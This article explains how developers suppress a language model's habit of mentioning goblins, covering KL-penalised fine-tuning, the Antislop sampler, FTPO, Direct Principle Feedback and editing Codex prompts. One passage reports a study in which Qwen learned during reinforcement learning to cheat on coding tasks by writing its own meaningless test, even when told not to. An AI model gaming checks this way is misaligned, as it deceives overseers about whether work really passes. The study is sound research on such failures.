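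The order of training also mattered. When the researchers first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained it again under one of the three other prompts, the average rate elsewhere rose from 0.4 to 68.0 per cent. This suggests one way OpenAI's feedback loop could have become so strong. If the fine-tuning examples with goblins had no Nerdy prompt attached, the model would have learned to use the word by default, and later training could have spread it further. OpenAI has not said which prompts accompanied those examples.

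One of the study's training prompts was the opening of the real Nerdy prompt, and the habit learned under it stayed mostly local, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the rest. This result differs from OpenAI's but doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI looked at relative increases, and a rare word can triple in frequency while remaining rare. A habit that counts as local in the study could still be a nuisance in ChatGPT, where even a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean a goblin in one of every 250 answers.

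Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep the habit local with an extra penalty during training:

L = L_task + E[D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ)]

The first term trains the model to produce the example answers. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model *f_θ* has moved from the original model *f₀* when neither has a system prompt. The model can therefore change under the training prompt, but the second term penalises changes to its usual behaviour.

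| Model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" | Goblins under that prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Mixing some of the original model's ordinary answers into the training data was simpler and worked about as well. The rate under other prompts fell to 4.0 per cent for Qwen and 5.4 per cent for Llama.

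A lab might use either method to keep a playful personality without making all the model's other answers playful. But both preserve the original model's behavior, including any existing habit of mentioning goblins, so GPT-5.4 would have been a late point to start using them.

The study also found that banning a trained behaviour in the prompt may reduce it only partly or not at all. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen to accept harmful requests. A system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered acceptance from 100 to 26.2 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none under the same prompt. In another, Qwen learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding problems by writing its own meaningless test. It cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under its training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it not to.

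Zhao and colleagues included OpenAI's goblin ban among the prompts under which they counted mentions of goblins. They report only an average that combines the ban with other prompts, so its own result can't be separated out. Even if the ban had stopped every mention, it would have changed that average by only two or three points.

### Blocking the words with software

A developer who can't retrain the model may be able to control how software picks the model's words. The crudest way to ban a word during decoding is to block a token outright, but a token is often only part of a word. *Antislop* gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may build from "cat" and "atonic". To block the word at its start, the software has to block "cat", which also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

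The paper's own tool, the Antislop Sampler, waits until the whole banned word or phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Here *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no ban) to 1 (practically a complete ban). Values in between give what the paper calls a soft ban, which lets a word through when the model has no good alternative.

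The paper illustrates this with a request for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" is on the banned list, the strength is 0.2, and the model has just written "The art of Tapestry". After "The art of", "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. The ban divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, giving 0.0099. The software also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so the software discards it and writes "Tapestry" again. It then stops checking for the word at that position, since it would otherwise keep going back.

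The choice of strength matters a great deal. At 0.4, the same ban would lower "Tapestry" to about 0.0001, a fifth of the probability of "Mural". If these were the only two candidates, the software would start an essay on weaving with "Mural" about five times out of six.

*Antislop* sensibly holds that a banned word should disappear from ordinary writing but remain available when someone asks for it. To test whether banned phrases remained available, the researchers asked for a 500-word story that used one exactly three times. With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of banned phrases from ordinary writing and fully allowed them in these stories. The model likely gave a phrase it had been told to use an even higher probability than it gave "Tapestry" in the example.

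A soft ban has a weakness with verbal tics because it lets a word through if its probability is high enough, whether or not the word is needed. After writing "a little perf", GPT-5.5 might give "gremlin" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. The arithmetic would be the same as for the tapestry, and "gremlin" would get through even though nobody had asked for one. A stronger ban would stop it, but might also block the name of the Gremlin query language.

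The paper tested the methods on fiction, using lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases. At full strength, the sampler removed all of them, and a language model rated the stories slightly higher than before. Plain token blocking with the longest list lowered the rating from 68 to 28 out of 100 and made the text repetitive and incoherent. A ban on six creatures would block far fewer tokens and should do much less damage.

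The sampler's main drawback is that it slows output, because the model has to rewrite part of its answer each time the software goes back. Output was 69 per cent slower with 1,000 banned patterns and 96 per cent slower with 8,000. The researchers call these worst cases, and a short list of creatures would rarely trigger the sampler. The sampler also needs a server that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and not every provider offers one.

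Software that controls tokens can also interfere with more than style. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a working system whose model stopped using its tools when they required its output to follow a fixed data format. The software enforced the format by blocking every token that did not fit it, including those that begin a tool call, so the model produced neatly formatted answers without looking anything up. Their remedy is to let the model finish its tool calls first and enforce the format only on the final answer.

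They did not test banned words, but a coding assistant could run into a similar problem. If software blocks the word "goblin" everywhere, the assistant can't open goblin.png. A hard ban should therefore apply only to the text that users read, though even there it would stop the assistant from telling them that goblin.png is missing.

### Training the words out

The sampler slows the model down, so *Antislop* also offers a way to train the suppression into the model's parameters. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token that began the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. For a story about a princess, the rejected token might begin the name "Elara", and the alternatives might be "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

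A common way to train on such choices is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The paper's own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), adjusts the model only at the point where the banned phrase would begin. It minimises three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_nontarget

The first term pushes the alternatives' scores above the rejected token's score and stops once they lead by a set margin. The second penalises changes to these tokens' scores only when they exceed a small allowance, and the third keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

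The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Language models gave the scores for writing and long stories. The variety score measures the range of vocabulary, with the original model at 100.

| Training | Patterns removed | Writing | Long stories | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
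| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

FTPO clearly did better than DPO, but with the shorter list, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59.0 to 55.9 per cent, and its long stories scored lower. With the longer list, neither score fell, so the losses may be partly noise. On Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers had to restrict the training to the model's output layer to avoid repetitive text, and the training removed only 66 per cent of the patterns.

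The safeguards protect the model's writing. When the researchers switched off the margin in the first term, suppression rose to 98 per cent but the writing score fell to 19.6, so a developer who measured only the drop in goblins would choose a version that writes badly. When the researchers held the scores of the relevant tokens more tightly, the writing was fine but suppression fell to 56 per cent.

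The main figures count only the listed patterns, so they don't show which expressions replaced them. If every "Elara" became a "Nadia", the suppression score would be perfect even though the new name was just as overused. The variety score helps somewhat because it would fall if the model used a smaller range of words overall, but one overused name would hardly affect it. *Antislop* also cites earlier work on translation in which models got around bans with small changes in spelling or closely related words. All of these tests used fiction, where one name is usually as good as another, so they provide little evidence about technical explanations.

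### An earlier approach: training models to obey bans

OpenAI's repairs and FTPO make particular words less likely everywhere. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) instead tried to train models to avoid whatever topic a prompt forbade, so that the same model could avoid American universities in one product and discuss them in another.

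Castricato and colleagues built a set of 162,000 artificial conversations around pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. In each conversation, the chatbot's last reply mentioned the forbidden one. The model that had written the conversations then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. The researchers used DPO to train models to prefer the rewritten reply to the original.

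The test used pairs that had not appeared in training, in conversations likely to lead to the forbidden topic. The table shows how often each model mentioned it:

| Model | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban had no effect on OpenHermes-13B, and a smaller version mentioned the topic slightly more often with the ban than without it. After training, the ban worked about as well as it did on GPT-4. Without a ban, the model still mentioned the topic as often as before, so it had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid the topics. Its scores on general tests changed little.

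The results are now mainly of historical interest. *Antislop* cited the study in 2025 as evidence that telling a model to avoid words has limited effect and may backfire. The Taboo and em dash tests suggest that this is too pessimistic for many newer models, although Rana's one-word tests show that a ban can still backfire. Castricato and colleagues also tested bans on only one topic at a time and left whole categories, such as "animals or creatures", to future work.

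### Taking the ban out

Even if a new model no longer has the habit, the ban will stay in the prompt until someone deletes it. People who inherit a prompt are often reluctant to delete a line because they don't know what it was for. When the company with the gremlin problem adds its ban, it should therefore briefly record that customers complained about creature metaphors, that 34 of 2,000 answers contained an unnecessary "gremlin", and that the line can be deleted when a new model produces fewer than 2 in 2,000 without it. It should also record who is responsible for checking. This record belongs in the project's change history, because putting it in the prompt would give the model another mention of gremlins to read.

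The person named should repeat the company's earlier test whenever the model changes, and must run it without the ban. If the assistant doesn't mention gremlins while the ban is in place, the new model may be free of the habit, or the ban may be suppressing it.

Developers have to do the same with other instructions that correct an old model's faults. In its prompting guidance for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says the model writes more concisely by default and recommends revisiting lines such as "be concise". If a developer keeps that line, the answers may become too short. A leftover ban on creatures is harder to notice, because the only sign may be a creature's name missing from an occasional answer.

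If the test goes well, the company should remove every copy of the ban at once, including any in other personalities and in project files. Provencher's advice for moving to GPT-6 Astra also covers skill descriptions and the prompts for individual tasks, where a copy is easy to forget. The company should then search the assembled prompt again to make sure no copy remains.

Removing the ban for a small share of customers first is safer. A test on 2,000 prepared tasks can miss the kinds of request that lead to gremlins, and a gradual change limits the number of people who see them. The company should keep the deleted line so that it can restore the ban within minutes.

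After that, it needs to watch the rate and know what counts as a real increase. If 10,000 answers a day normally contain 5 unnecessary gremlins, the daily count will vary by chance, and an alarm set at 10 would go off by accident about once a month. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off about every other day, which is quick enough for a harmless habit. Someone should read the answers before acting on an alarm, because ten questions about the Gremlin query language in one day would also set it off.

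### The command that deletes the goblin lines

OpenAI's published command for bringing the goblins back shows how much can depend on the way a prompt is laid out. It works in four steps:

1. `mktemp` creates an empty temporary file for the new instructions.
2. `jq -r` finds the entry for GPT-5.5 in Codex's local list of models and prints its `base_instructions`.
3. `grep -vi 'goblins'` removes every line that contains "goblins", in capitals or small letters, and saves the rest in the file.
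4. `codex` starts with GPT-5.5 and uses that file as its instructions.

The letter *r* in the second step is essential. Codex's list stores the whole prompt as one long line, with codes where the line breaks should be. The option turns those codes into real line breaks. Without it, `grep` would see a single line containing "goblins" and delete the entire prompt. (Codex would not start in that case, because the command runs the last step only if `grep` has kept at least one line.)

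With real line breaks, the command removes little besides the goblin rule. In the passage Gizmodo reproduced, that rule is a separate list item, so the rule before it about matching the tone to the personality stays. Willison quoted the goblin rule as a single sentence, so the command also removes the ban on raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures, along with the exception.

Using the same command on another prompt could delete text the developer wants to keep. If a developer had written "Never talk about goblins. Never delete files without permission." on one line, the command would remove both rules. It would also delete a harmless line that mentioned goblins, such as an example from a game.

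The command can also delete too little. It matches "goblins" but not "goblin", so a line that says "Do not use the word 'goblin'" would survive. It would also miss a separate ban on gremlins, and it would miss any ban in the user's own project files because it reads only the base instructions. In Codex, it also leaves in place the rule against "coined metaphors" in final answers, so a user who runs it to get more goblins may see them mainly in the progress updates.

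For a permanent change, a developer should search for the lines, read them, and delete them by hand. This takes a few minutes longer, but it helps avoid accidentally deleting a rule that is still needed, such as one about deleting files.

### What happened after GPT-5.5

It is unclear whether the goblin line is still in the Codex prompts for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or GPT-6.2, or whether those models still have the habit. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the repairs should make goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong place, but does not name the first model to include all of them.

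When OpenAI includes a model's prompt in its public models.json file, anyone can search that model's entry for the ban. If the ban is still there, OpenAI may have found that the new model needs it, or may have copied the old prompt without testing. If it is gone, the training repairs may have worked, or someone may have shortened the prompt for other reasons. The search should also cover differently worded rules, since a general instruction about plain language could have replaced the list of creatures.

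The more useful check is to run GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.5 on the same requests, with no creature ban for either, and compare how often they mention goblins. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely, so a lower count might reflect only its shorter answers. The comparison should therefore include mentions per 1,000 words as well as the share of answers that mention goblins.
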